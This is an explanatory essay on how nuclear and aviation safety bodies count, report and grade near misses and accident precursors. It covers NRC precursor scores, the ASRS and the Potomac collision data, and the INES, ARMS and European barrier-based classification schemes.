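A February 1980 event at Crystal River, in Florida, supports this explanation. A relief valve again stuck open, and about 70 per cent of one set of instruments failed or gave inaccurate readings. This time the operator decided there was too little information to justify stopping the emergency injection. About 43,000 gallons of reactor water spilled into the containment building, but the core was unharmed. The event's score in the NRC's list is 5 × 10⁻³, five times the score for Davis-Besse, although the crew there had made the more dangerous choice.

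The first study found that human error had played a part in 38 per cent of the significant precursors, often by leaving equipment unable to work. But it is much harder to estimate the probability that a crew will misread an accident and take the wrong action.

Some events have also followed accident paths that were missing from analysts' models. Basin and colleagues describe a 1979 loss of feedwater at Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, that followed a sequence not included in the plant's own risk assessment. Wheatley and colleagues cite an estimate that the NRC's models failed to capture 30 per cent of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Precursor analysis helps to reveal such gaps, but only after an event follows a missing path. Until then, the scores given to other events leave that path out.

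### The corroded reactor head

In early 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that coolant leaking through cracked nozzles had corroded the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid that holds in the coolant under pressure. The damage had developed unrecognised over several years. If the head had given way, the plant would have needed its emergency pumps to inject water and later to recirculate it from a sump in the building's floor. Debris might have clogged the sump, and the pumps might have failed during recirculation.

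The NRC put the combined chance of core damage from these faults at 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. No event since has scored 10⁻³ or higher. The programme can score a degraded condition only after someone finds it, so the corrosion was missing from its counts, and from any estimate based on them, while it was spreading.

The scoring was also slow. On 31 March 2003, 13 months after the event date in the NRC's list, the agency's staff had still not produced a preliminary score. Travers (2003), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP)*, told the NRC's commissioners to expect one in July if laboratory tests of the damaged steel had finished by then. Analysts have failure rates for pumps and generators because plants test them regularly, but they had no such record for a corroded reactor head, so the NRC had to start a research project to estimate the probability that the head would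 break. Alongside that work, the staff were analysing eight other potential precursors that involved the same kind of cracks.

By then the NRC was also using the scores to judge its own performance, and one of its goals was to have no more than one significant precursor a year. In the same year as the Davis-Besse discovery, a design fault threatened all the auxiliary feedwater pumps at both reactors of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin. The preliminary score for each reactor was 7 × 10⁻⁴, with a 90 per cent range from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The NRC used the average and reported that it expected to meet its goal. If it had used 10⁻³, the top of the range, it would have counted two more significant precursors and missed the goal.

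### What the number of precursors can show

The number of precursors can rise while the risk falls. The programme found about 15 a year in 1969–1979 and 29 a year in 1980–1981, even though the estimated accident rate was much lower in the second period. Part of the increase came from having more reactors.

Changes in method make longer comparisons harder. Sattison's tables show 43 precursors with scores between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ in the five years from 1987 to 1991, but only four in the four years from 1994 to 1997. Between those periods, the NRC adopted plant reviews and plant-specific models, and it gave more credit for backup equipment and recovery procedures. Some of the fall may reflect safer plants, but the counts cannot show how much. Travers explains that the staff left the years before 1993 out of their trend analysis because of this added credit, and Sattison advises against drawing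 overall risk trends from the programme's reports.

The NRC thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low, because reviewers usually dismissed the failure of one piece of equipment if another could do its job. In that case, the number of precursors would have fallen more than the records show. The NRC also accepts that the simpler calculations used before 1992 may have exaggerated some scores, which would mean that the risk from precursors has fallen less than the records show.

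For 2015–2024, Hunter reports 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, each carried as much risk as about 67 of the others. Avoiding half of the other 72 would have cut the total risk by less than a fifth, while one more event like the worst two would have raised it by about a third.

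Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade in the number of precursors or in an index of their combined risk. He takes the absence of any significant increase as a sign that the plants' efforts to manage risk, and the NRC's oversight, are working. For the most serious events, there is too little evidence to support that conclusion. If the underlying rate of such events had doubled from two a decade to four, there would still be about a 24 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer in ten years.

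Counts are more informative about common faults. Hunter reports 16 precursors involving failed emergency diesel generators in the three years to 2024, matching the programme's record from 1990–1992. This increase isn't statistically significant over the full decade either, but it points to a specific type of equipment that engineers can inspect.

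## How does aviation get near misses reported, and what becomes of the reports?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

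Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered this only after landing, so they must have escaped by luck. According to *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a paper published by NASA, the pilots reported the event to United's new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned all its pilots. United had no established way to warn other airlines.

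Accounts differ on whether the regulator also knew. The timeline in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* indicates that United shared the information only within the company. *Secret is safe*, from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that United told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information. The warning didn't reach TWA's crew in either account.

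After the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recommended a national system for reporting incidents. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the FAA responded by starting a programme in 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so they had good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. A crew that misreads a chart and lands safely may leave no evidence for an inspector to find, unlike a failed pump at a nuclear plant.

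The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's researchers also wanted the data for their work on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In its first three months it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. ASRS also publishes a newsletter, *Callback*.

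### What happens to a report

Anyone involved in aviation may file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs action, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to act. The analysts also combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study, which may include phoning the reporter.

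NASA then returns the strip at the top of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing. It deletes its own copy of those details and destroys the original report. The FAA says it may not ask for, and NASA may not reveal, anything that would identify the reporter. Fewer than 20 per cent of reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Anonymity protects reporters, but it also means nobody can later ask them a question the analysts didn't think of at the time.

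People who file reports get two kinds of legal protection. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. It also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the person can prove that they filed within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, the waiver applies even if the FAA had already heard about the event from someone else.

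Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and the waiver also excludes events that show a person to be unqualified or incompetent. If two crews make the same honest mistake and only one has an accident, only the other can benefit from reporting it. This makes more sense as a rule for collecting reports, since investigators will study an accident anyway, while a near miss may stay unknown unless somebody reports it. It would be a bad rule for grading events because it depends on the outcome.

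The ASRS cannot correct a hazard itself. In 2023 it sent an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but agreed to enlarge and move the X painted on a piece of pavement so that pilots wouldn't think the area was in use. Another alert that year led the FAA to discover that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern. Accident records would not reveal a fault like that until it had contributed to a crash.

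NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the totals so far at more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the February reports, and controllers filed 266.

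Most ASRS reports now reach NASA through airlines. In a 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100 from their own reporting programs. NASA puts the cost of processing ASRS reports at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

### Company schemes, flight data and European law

The usual airline scheme is an Aviation Safety Action Program, which an airline sets up by agreement with its pilots' union and the FAA. Representatives of all three review the reports and decide how to respond. Nobody may discipline a pilot on the basis of an accepted report. A company scheme can find problems specific to one airline, but *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad. If it doesn't share its reports, other airlines can't learn from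 them, as happened in 1974.

Automatic recording can capture a near miss even if nobody notices or admits a mistake. Airlines copy data from flight recorders and search it for signs of danger, including alerts from the collision avoidance system, which first warns pilots about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. Nearly all flights record the instructions, but only about 42 per cent record the earlier warnings, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A recorder can show how close two aircraft came, but only the crew can say whether they misheard a clearance or expected the other aircraft to turn.

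The European Union relies more on mandatory reporting. Under its Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report listed types of event within 72 hours, and their organisations must pass the reports to a national authority. Organisations and authorities must also run voluntary reporting schemes for other events and hazards. The law generally protects people who report honest mistakes, but not those who committed wilful misconduct or showed serious disregard for an obvious risk.

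A legal duty to report leaves less to the reporter's judgement, but it doesn't help with events nobody noticed, and people can ignore it. American controllers must report certain events too, such as aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. One air traffic safety specialist, who would speak to the NTSB only after she had retired, described multiple occasions when such events went unreported.

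### Why voluntary reports give no rates

The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = flights × near misses per flight × share of near misses reported

A voluntary scheme counts only the near misses that people report. Suppose it receives 20 reports from an airport one year and 40 the next. Near misses per flight may have doubled, traffic may have doubled, or pilots may have gone from reporting 10 per cent of their near misses to reporting 20 per cent. The reports alone can't show which. Radar or airport records can supply the number of flights, but the share of near misses reported would still be unknown.

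That share probably differs between kinds of event. A pilot who fears a penalty has a personal reason to file that a pilot who only notices a badly placed sign lacks. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* accepts that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one.

A falling number of reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports from the foundation's members, fewer than the year before. The foundation calls the fall an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures are working, but it also plans to check whether "Reporting Fatigue" could explain it. The FAA stopped adding reports of near midair collisions to its public database in 2021 because it was changing its software, so someone counting the entries would wrongly conclude that such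 events had ceased.

Random sampling would avoid much of this problem, because researchers would choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to come forward. NASA tried this with a survey of airline pilots. Congress's audit office, the GAO, judged the project a successful proof of concept but concluded that NASA would have to correct weaknesses in the survey's method before restarting it.

Sensors can find events that nobody reported. Pilots can report drones to the FAA, but only those they see, and they often misjudge the distance. *Three Case Studies on Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Near Midair* therefore combined a drone detector with the position signals that aircraft broadcast near a major American airport. A study using the same kind of data found 24 close calls in nearly three years, 14 of them in 2020, according to General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between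 airplanes and drones* (2023). The investigation of a collision in Washington provided a much larger set of sensor records to compare with people's reports.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was landing on runway 33. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a published route that crossed the approach to that runway. According to the NTSB, a helicopter at 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would have been about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path.

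The controller relied on the helicopter's crew to see the jet and keep clear of it, an arrangement called visual separation. The instructor pilot twice said the crew had the jet in sight, but the NTSB concluded that they had not positively identified it. The helicopter was also flying above the route's height limit.

After the crash, analysts in an FAA data-sharing programme searched radar records of airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. They found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB's final report confirms both figures.

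When the NTSB's chair announced the larger figure in March 2025, she said the data came from a voluntary reporting system, according to FlightGlobal. The final report attributes both figures to radar. Airline pilots also filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, but that is a separate count that happens to be the same number.

Because the analysts also knew the number of flights, they could calculate rates, which voluntary reports don't allow. Airlines made 944,179 take-offs and landings in the period, so the wider kind of encounter happened about once in every 62 and the closer kind about once in every 11,000.

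The NTSB gathered figures from several other sources, which cover different periods.

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls with helicopters | 18 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 8 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 2 |
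| ASRS database | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | 1 |
| Airliners' flight recorders | Instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 20 |
| Radar | Encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | 67 |
| Radar | Encounters within one nautical mile and 400 feet | 4,700 |

The number of encounters within 500 feet on radar was nearly four times the number of close calls that airline pilots reported. The table compares totals, not individual events, so it doesn't show what share of those encounters pilots reported. A pilot who had the helicopter in view throughout might not report passing within 500 feet of it, while another might report a helicopter that was further away. The same event can also appear in more than one scheme. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that reports alone would have made close encounters look rarer than they were.

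Automatic records can mislead too. Near Reagan National, collision avoidance systems issued 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, which made the airport look safer than average. But to limit false alarms, the system on the jet that crashed doesn't give those instructions below 900 feet during a descent, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The comparison therefore left out the part of the approach where airliners and helicopters came closest.

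### Who had the data, and why nobody acted

The Army had almost no information about the danger. Its near-miss database contained no events near the airport, it didn't collect safety data from its helicopters' flights, and it didn't take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme. Yet radar data from the 13 months before the crash showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the relevant stretch of the route had exceeded the height limit at least once.

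The airline, PSA, had its pilots' reports and its recorder data but no access to the radar counts. Its pilots had to report when the collision-avoidance system told them to climb or descend, but not when it gave the earlier warnings. Below 900 feet, the system gives only warnings, so pilots didn't have to report conflicts there. Helicopter pilots often never learned that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. When one helicopter operator learned that it had set one off, it changed its procedures.

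The FAA had access to nearly all these sources, but before the crash it hadn't used its radar records to track close encounters or helicopters flying too high. It also had no standard definition of how close was too close. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the NTSB's board that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. She led the group the NTSB formed to determine what data had existed and who could have seen it.

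One FAA system searched for dangerous encounters. It scored each one by how close the aircraft were, how close they were about to get and how fast they were closing, and sent those that passed a threshold to human reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes four months after the crash, it sent them 874 encounters from the area around the airport. The reviewers classed none as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused on whether people had followed the rules. An encounter can comply with the rules and still be dangerous, especially if the rules allow one pilot's eyesight to be the main safeguard.

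In 2022 the FAA introduced another review, meant to identify what had made an encounter more or less risky. The agency withdrew the review for revision after three months, and by January 2026 it still had no date for nationwide use.

Controllers had already warned about the route, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the failure. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and controllers at the airport formed a working group in response. The group proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. The group also asked the FAA to mark the places with the most conflicts as "hotspots" on helicopter pilots' charts. The FAA refused, arguing in part that the term applied only to movements on the ground. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns.

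The number of close encounters may be weak evidence that this airport was unusually dangerous, because investigators searched its records only after the crash. A similar search at another busy airport might also find thousands of encounters, many between pilots who could see each other clearly. This objection doesn't apply to the working group's proposals, because the controllers made them years before the crash.

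The NTSB recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of them and promptly tell everyone involved in one. These changes would improve the count, but a count doesn't measure how dangerous the encounters were. The 85 closest ones happened at a rate of about 26 a year. If each had a 1-in-50 chance of ending in a collision, there would be a collision about every two years on average, compared with about every 190 years if the chance was 1 in 5,000. Having 85 encounters without a collision is consistent with either figure, since even at 1 in 50 it would happen about 18 per cent of the time.

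To narrow that range, an analyst would need to know what could still have prevented a collision in each case, for example, whether the pilots had seen each other and whether an alarm would have sounded in time. At Reagan National, the FAA had records of the near misses but no sound way to grade them.

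## How is an event graded by the barriers that remain?

The NRC can calculate the probability of core damage because it has a risk model of each plant and records of how often pumps and generators fail. An analyst without such a model can still identify the barriers between an event and an accident and judge how strong they were. One scheme from the nuclear industry and two from aviation turn that judgement into a grade.

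### Counting layers at nuclear sites

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is best known for rating accidents, such as Chernobyl at Level 7 and Three Mile Island at Level 5. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to help the public understand how serious an event was. Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Level 0 is for events with no safety significance. The designers meant each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

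Most events at nuclear sites harm nobody, and a scale based only on harm would put them all at Level 0. Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), assessors therefore also rate damage to "defence in depth", the practice of placing several safeguards between a hazard and an accident. This rating goes no higher than Level 3. Separate criteria cover failures of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, so a core that melts inside an intact containment building can rate above Level 3 even if it harms nobody.

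For research reactors, fuel plants, shut-down power reactors and some other sites, assessors rate this damage with the "safety layers approach". They start with the worst accident that could physically happen if every safeguard related to the event failed, even if the site's safety analysis doesn't include it. A small research reactor holds too little radioactive material to cause an accident above Level 4, but a power reactor could cause one even when shut down.

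The assessor then counts the independent layers, including the one that stopped the event, that would still have had to fail for that accident to happen. The number of layers and the worst possible accident together give a basic rating.

| Safety layers left | Worst accident at Levels 5–7 | Worst accident at Levels 3–4 | Worst accident at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
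| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A layer should fail only about once in every 100 times it is needed. If the layers are independent, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 100 with one layer left, 1 in 10,000 with two and 1 in a million with three. In the bottom row, an event that left one sound safeguard, with a 99 per cent chance of working, gets the same basic rating as an event that left none and ended harmlessly by luck.

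Much of the grading consists of deciding which safeguards count as separate layers. Suppose the interlock on a door fails and a worker enters a shielded cell while a strong radiation source is exposed. The worst outcome is a fatal dose to one person, so the middle column applies. Two alarms are still working, but both rely on the same worker noticing and leaving, so the assessor counts them as one layer and rates the event at Level 2. If one of the alarms also triggered a machine that lowered the source back into its shield, the assessor would count two layers and rate the event at Level 1.

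The assessor can raise the basic rating by one level if the event revealed a common-cause failure, poor procedures or a weak safety culture, but not above the figure in the bottom row. The assessor can also lower the rating. The manual suggests Level 0 if the only remaining layer was exceptionally reliable, such as a reactor's pressure vessel. A long time to act can have the same effect, provided the staff would have had several practical ways to prevent the accident.

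Some faults, such as a crack in a pipe, make a failure more likely without removing a safety layer. The assessor rates the event as if the pipe had broken, then lowers the rating according to how likely the crack was to lead to a break. The manual leaves the size of that reduction to judgement.

The manual has a separate method for operating reactors, based on how badly a safety function was weakened and how likely it was to be needed. In one of its examples for this method, a fire in a turbine building cut off all electrical power, and the crew improvised by cooling the reactor with water from diesel fire pumps, which were not a normal safety system. The IAEA accepts that cooling was "just adequate" but still rates the event at Level 3, because no safety systems were available and any one of several further failures could have caused an accident. The industry was less cautious with Browns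 Ferry, giving it a low score that relied on improvised sources of water.

### Two questions for an airline

Airlines traditionally graded an event by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. Nisula (2008) used an invented event in *Operational Risk Management* to explain why this works badly. An aircraft with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of a runway because a maintenance error has weakened its brakes, and the only damage is a few burst tyres. The assessor could base the severity on the tyres, an overrun with a few deaths or the death of everyone aboard. The assessor could also base the likelihood on the same maintenance error, another near-overrun or an actual overrun.

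The method also goes wrong when an airline adds up its scores, because the total includes frequency twice, once in each score and again in the number of scores. Suppose the severity is 10 and the likelihood score equals the number of similar events that year. A single event scores 10. Four events score 40 each, for a total of 160, so four times as many events produce 16 times as much apparent risk.

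Nisula was presenting the work of the Airline Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) group. Its members, safety staff from airlines and other organisations, had been developing a replacement since June 2007. In their method, Event Risk Classification, the assessor decides what the most probable accident would have been if the event had escalated, and how effective the remaining barriers were at preventing it. The method leaves out how often such events happen. The assessor uses the two answers to find a number in a matrix, shown here in its December 2008 version.

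| Most probable accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the aircraft, or three or more deaths | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| One or two deaths, several serious injuries or major damage | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or minor damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No possible injury or damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021) defines the column headings. "Effective" normally means several good barriers. "Limited" means an abnormal situation that is harder to manage but leaves a considerable safety margin. "Minimal" means that some barriers were in place but had little combined effect. "Not effective" means that the accident happened, or that only pure luck or exceptional skill could have prevented it. The assessor ignores barriers that had already failed.

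The "not effective" column meets the requirement that a grade should not depend on the outcome. If only luck could prevent two aircraft from colliding, the event scores 2,500 whether or not they collide. The column treats exceptional skill the same as luck, which is reasonable because an airline can't rely on having an exceptional pilot on every flight.

Each number also has a colour. An airline should investigate a red event immediately, look more closely at a yellow one, and record a green one in its database. Frequency counts when the airline adds up the numbers, for example to compare the risk from unstable landing approaches at different airports. The total represents the risk the airline has already taken. ARMS designed a separate method to estimate future risk, and that method includes how often a hazard arises.

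These totals can exaggerate the importance of well-protected events. For any event that could have caused harm, each step up in severity multiplies the number by five, but going from effective barriers to none multiplies it by only 50. Fifty events with catastrophic potential and effective barriers add up to 2,500, the same as one crash. If the barriers in each event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the expected number of crashes across all 50 would be 0.005. The numbers are useful for deciding which report to read first, but they aren't proportional to the chance of an accident.

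### Eight barriers with fixed weights

The European Union built on the ARMS method to design the European Risk Classification Scheme, a common scheme for its national aviation authorities. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the scheme, which has applied since 1 January 2021. An assessor must grade the risk of an event, not its actual outcome.

The grade is a letter followed by a digit. To find the letter, the assessor picks the most likely kind of accident from a list of ten, including a collision in the air, a collision on a runway, a fire and a security breach. The assessor then estimates how many people could have died, mainly from the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated area. For a runway collision, the letter is X for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, I for one and E for none. Some kinds of accident have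 a lower maximum grade. An aircraft leaving the runway cannot score above S, so Nisula's near-overrun would not get an X despite its 110 passengers.

The digit measures how much protection was left. It is based on eight barriers, which the annex to the regulation lists in the order they would normally act.

| Barrier | What it includes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
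| 2. Tactical planning | Preparation before the flight or other activity | 2 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | Rules that people can understand and do follow | 3 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | People noticing a hazard and dealing with it | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems | Alarms that work and that people obey | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | Escape from a developing accident | 1 |
| 7. Protections | Anything that limits the outcome, including "providence" | 1 |
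| 8. Low energy | Applies only to ground damage, runway excursions and injuries | 1 |

The assessor first identifies the *stopping barrier*, the one that ended the event. Barriers earlier in the list are not counted, because they did not prevent the accident. The assessor classes each later barrier as "remaining", "failed" or "not applicable", and adds "known" or "assumed" to the first two to show how certain the classification is. To get the digit, the assessor adds the weights of the stopping barrier and every barrier classed as "remaining", halves the total and rounds up. The digit ranges from 0, when no barrier was left and the accident happened, to 9.

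The letter and digit together determine the colour and a numerical value, which authorities use to add up the risk from many events.

| Letter | Red | Yellow | Green | Value if the digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X0–X2 | X3–X4 | X5–X9 | 1,000,000 |
| S | S0–S2 | S3–S4 | S5–S9 | 500,000 |
| M | M0–M1 | M2–M3 | M4–M9 | 100,000 |
| I | I0 | I1–I2 | I3–I9 | 10,000 |
| E | None | E0–E1 | E2–E9 | 1,000 |

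Each increase of one in the digit divides the value by ten, so X0 has a value of 1,000,000 and X9 a value of 0.001. This range avoids the main problem with adding up the ARMS numbers, because even a million well-protected events at X9 would total only 1,000. An event with no likelihood of an accident gets the letter A and a value of 0.

These weights imply a failure rate for each barrier. Two points make an accident ten times less likely, so one point makes it about three times less likely. A warning system, with three points, should therefore fail about one time in 30, and a late recovery, with one point, about one time in three. The annex gives no data to support the weights.

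### One runway incursion, two endings

Suppose an airliner with 150 passengers begins its take-off in fog while another aircraft, whose crew has misread a taxi instruction, is crossing the runway ahead. In one version, sensors detect the conflict, an alarm sounds, and the controller orders the airliner to stop, which it does well short of the other aircraft. In the other version, the alarm doesn't sound, and the airliner's captain sees the other aircraft at the last moment and swerves past it.

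Under Event Risk Classification, the most probable accident in both versions is a collision with many deaths, so the top row of the matrix applies. When the alarm works, an assessor could reasonably call the remaining barriers "limited", for a score of 100. When the captain swerves, the score is 500 if the assessor calls the barriers "minimal", or 2,500 if the escape took luck or exceptional skill. The swerve therefore scores 5 or 25 times as high as the working alarm, depending on how the assessor judges the captain's manoeuvre.

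Under the European scheme, both versions get an X. When the alarm stops the event, the assessor counts the alarm, late recovery and protections. These add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which gives a digit of 3. When the swerve stops it, only late recovery and protections count. These add up to 2, which gives a digit of 1.

| Scheme | Stopped by the alarm | Stopped by the swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Event Risk Classification | 100 | 500 or 2,500 |
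| European scheme, if protections remained | X3, yellow, value 1,000 | X1, red, value 100,000 |
| European scheme, if protections failed | X2, red, value 10,000 | X1, red, value 100,000 |

The last row is hard to judge because it is unclear what would have protected the passengers in a collision at take-off speed. If the assessor decides that nothing would have, the event with the working alarm loses one of the lightest barriers in the scheme, and its weights add up to 4 instead of 5. Its digit then falls to 2, its colour changes from yellow to red and its value rises tenfold. The grade for the swerve doesn't change, because totals of 1 and 2 both give a digit of 1.

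Fixed weights also hide differences between events. A pilot is much less likely to see another aircraft in fog than on a clear morning, but late recovery is worth one point in both. An assessor using Event Risk Classification can allow for the fog when judging the barriers. The European scheme is less flexible so that authorities in different countries grade events the same way.

Suppose instead that the alarm doesn't sound, the captain doesn't react, and the aircraft miss each other by a few metres. The only barrier left to count is protections, because that category includes "providence". The total is 1 and the grade is X1, so a lucky escape gets the same grade as the captain's successful last-moment swerve. The scheme does distinguish the two in its separate record of which barrier prevented the accident.

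If every barrier had failed in the same way but the aircraft had collided, the grade would have been X0, with a value of 1,000,000. Because the aircraft missed by a few metres, through luck, the value was a tenth of that, even though the regulation requires assessors to ignore the outcome. An authority that wanted to remove this effect could give no weight to providence and grade both the near miss and the collision X0.

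### Would two assessors give the same grade?

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, reviewed Event Risk Classification in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024). The review concludes that judging barriers after an event, with help from experts, is "far less subjective" than using an ordinary risk matrix, though it accepts that some subjectivity remains. Chakib describes the European scheme as less prone to bias than its predecessor. Neither source cites a study in which several assessors independently graded the same events, so their claims about consistency rest on the schemes' design.

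Small disagreements between assessors can greatly change an event's value. Two assessors who choose neighbouring columns of the ARMS matrix for a harmful event will give it values that differ by a factor of two or five, or by up to 25 if they also choose neighbouring rows. Disagreeing about which barrier stopped the event can make an even larger difference in the European scheme. Suppose the alarm in the runway example sounds just as the captain sees the other aircraft and brakes. An assessor who credits the alarm would grade the event X3. One who thinks the alarm came too late to help would credit the captain and grade it X1, which has a value 100 times as high.

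ICAO also lists more basic limitations of the ARMS method. Each organisation must model its own barriers before it can use the method, and the method assumes that accidents develop along a single line from cause to effect. The working group no longer meets, and nobody has reviewed the method since 2010.

### When nobody knows whether a barrier would have worked

If an event stops before it reaches a barrier, there is little evidence of whether that barrier would have worked. Suppose the controller in the runway example notices the other aircraft early and stops the airliner before the alarm would sound. The stopping barrier is now situational awareness. If the alarm was working, the weights add up to 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the grade is X4, which is yellow and worth 100. If the alarm was broken, the total is 4 and the grade is X2, which is red and worth 10,000.

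If nobody has checked the alarm, the assessor must class it as "remaining assumed" or "failed assumed". The calculation treats an assumption the same as a known fact. The annex gives no explicit rule for choosing between the two classes, but only its definition of "failed assumed" mentions having little or no information, which may mean that an unknown barrier should count as failed. Choosing "remaining assumed" instead lowers the value by a factor of 100, and the final grade doesn't show that the choice was a guess.

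Event Risk Classification has no category for a barrier whose condition is unknown. The assessor makes one judgement about all the barriers together, using knowledge of what normally protects a flight in that situation. This is quick, but someone who later reads a rating of "limited" can't tell whether the assessor checked that an alarm worked or assumed it did.

The INES manual is stricter about what counts as a layer. An installed radiation alarm counts only if it "can be shown to be reliable" and staff would respond correctly and quickly enough. Because the public needs information quickly, the IAEA recommends a provisional rating based on what is known and on expert judgement, followed by a final rating and an explanation of any difference.

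Testing a barrier after an event can show whether it would have worked. In one of the manual's examples, it was unclear how much of a reactor's emergency power would have worked if outside power had failed. Later tests showed that two sets of equipment had been available, as the plant's rules required, so the basic rating was Level 0. The final rating was Level 1 because workers had broken the plant's technical rules without justification.

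## When does counting barriers mislead?

A count of barriers is a good guide to danger only if the barriers fail for separate reasons. An assessor who adds up barrier weights under the European scheme in effect multiplies failure probabilities, which gives the wrong answer if one cause can defeat several barriers at once. A count also misleads if a barrier has decayed without anyone noticing, or if an accident can happen while every barrier works as designed. Safety researchers have discussed these problems for decades, mostly in disputes over the "Swiss-cheese model" of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester.

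### Slices and holes

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, drew on major accidents of the 1980s, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, to distinguish two ways people contribute to such accidents. *Active failures* are errors and violations by people directly operating a system, such as pilots and control room operators, and do immediate harm. *Latent failures* are decisions by designers, managers or maintenance staff that weaken a system long before an accident begins. The Chernobyl operators committed active failures when they switched off one safety system after another. An alarm so unreliable that staff no longer trust it is a latent failure.

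Reason supported the distinction with an analysis by INPO, the American nuclear industry body, of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. INPO identified 387 root causes, and operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Most of the others came from maintenance or from management decisions. These shares depend partly on how far back investigators look, because deeper investigations tend to find more latent failures.

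In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Active failures make holes that soon close, while latent conditions, as he now called the older weaknesses, can leave holes open for years.

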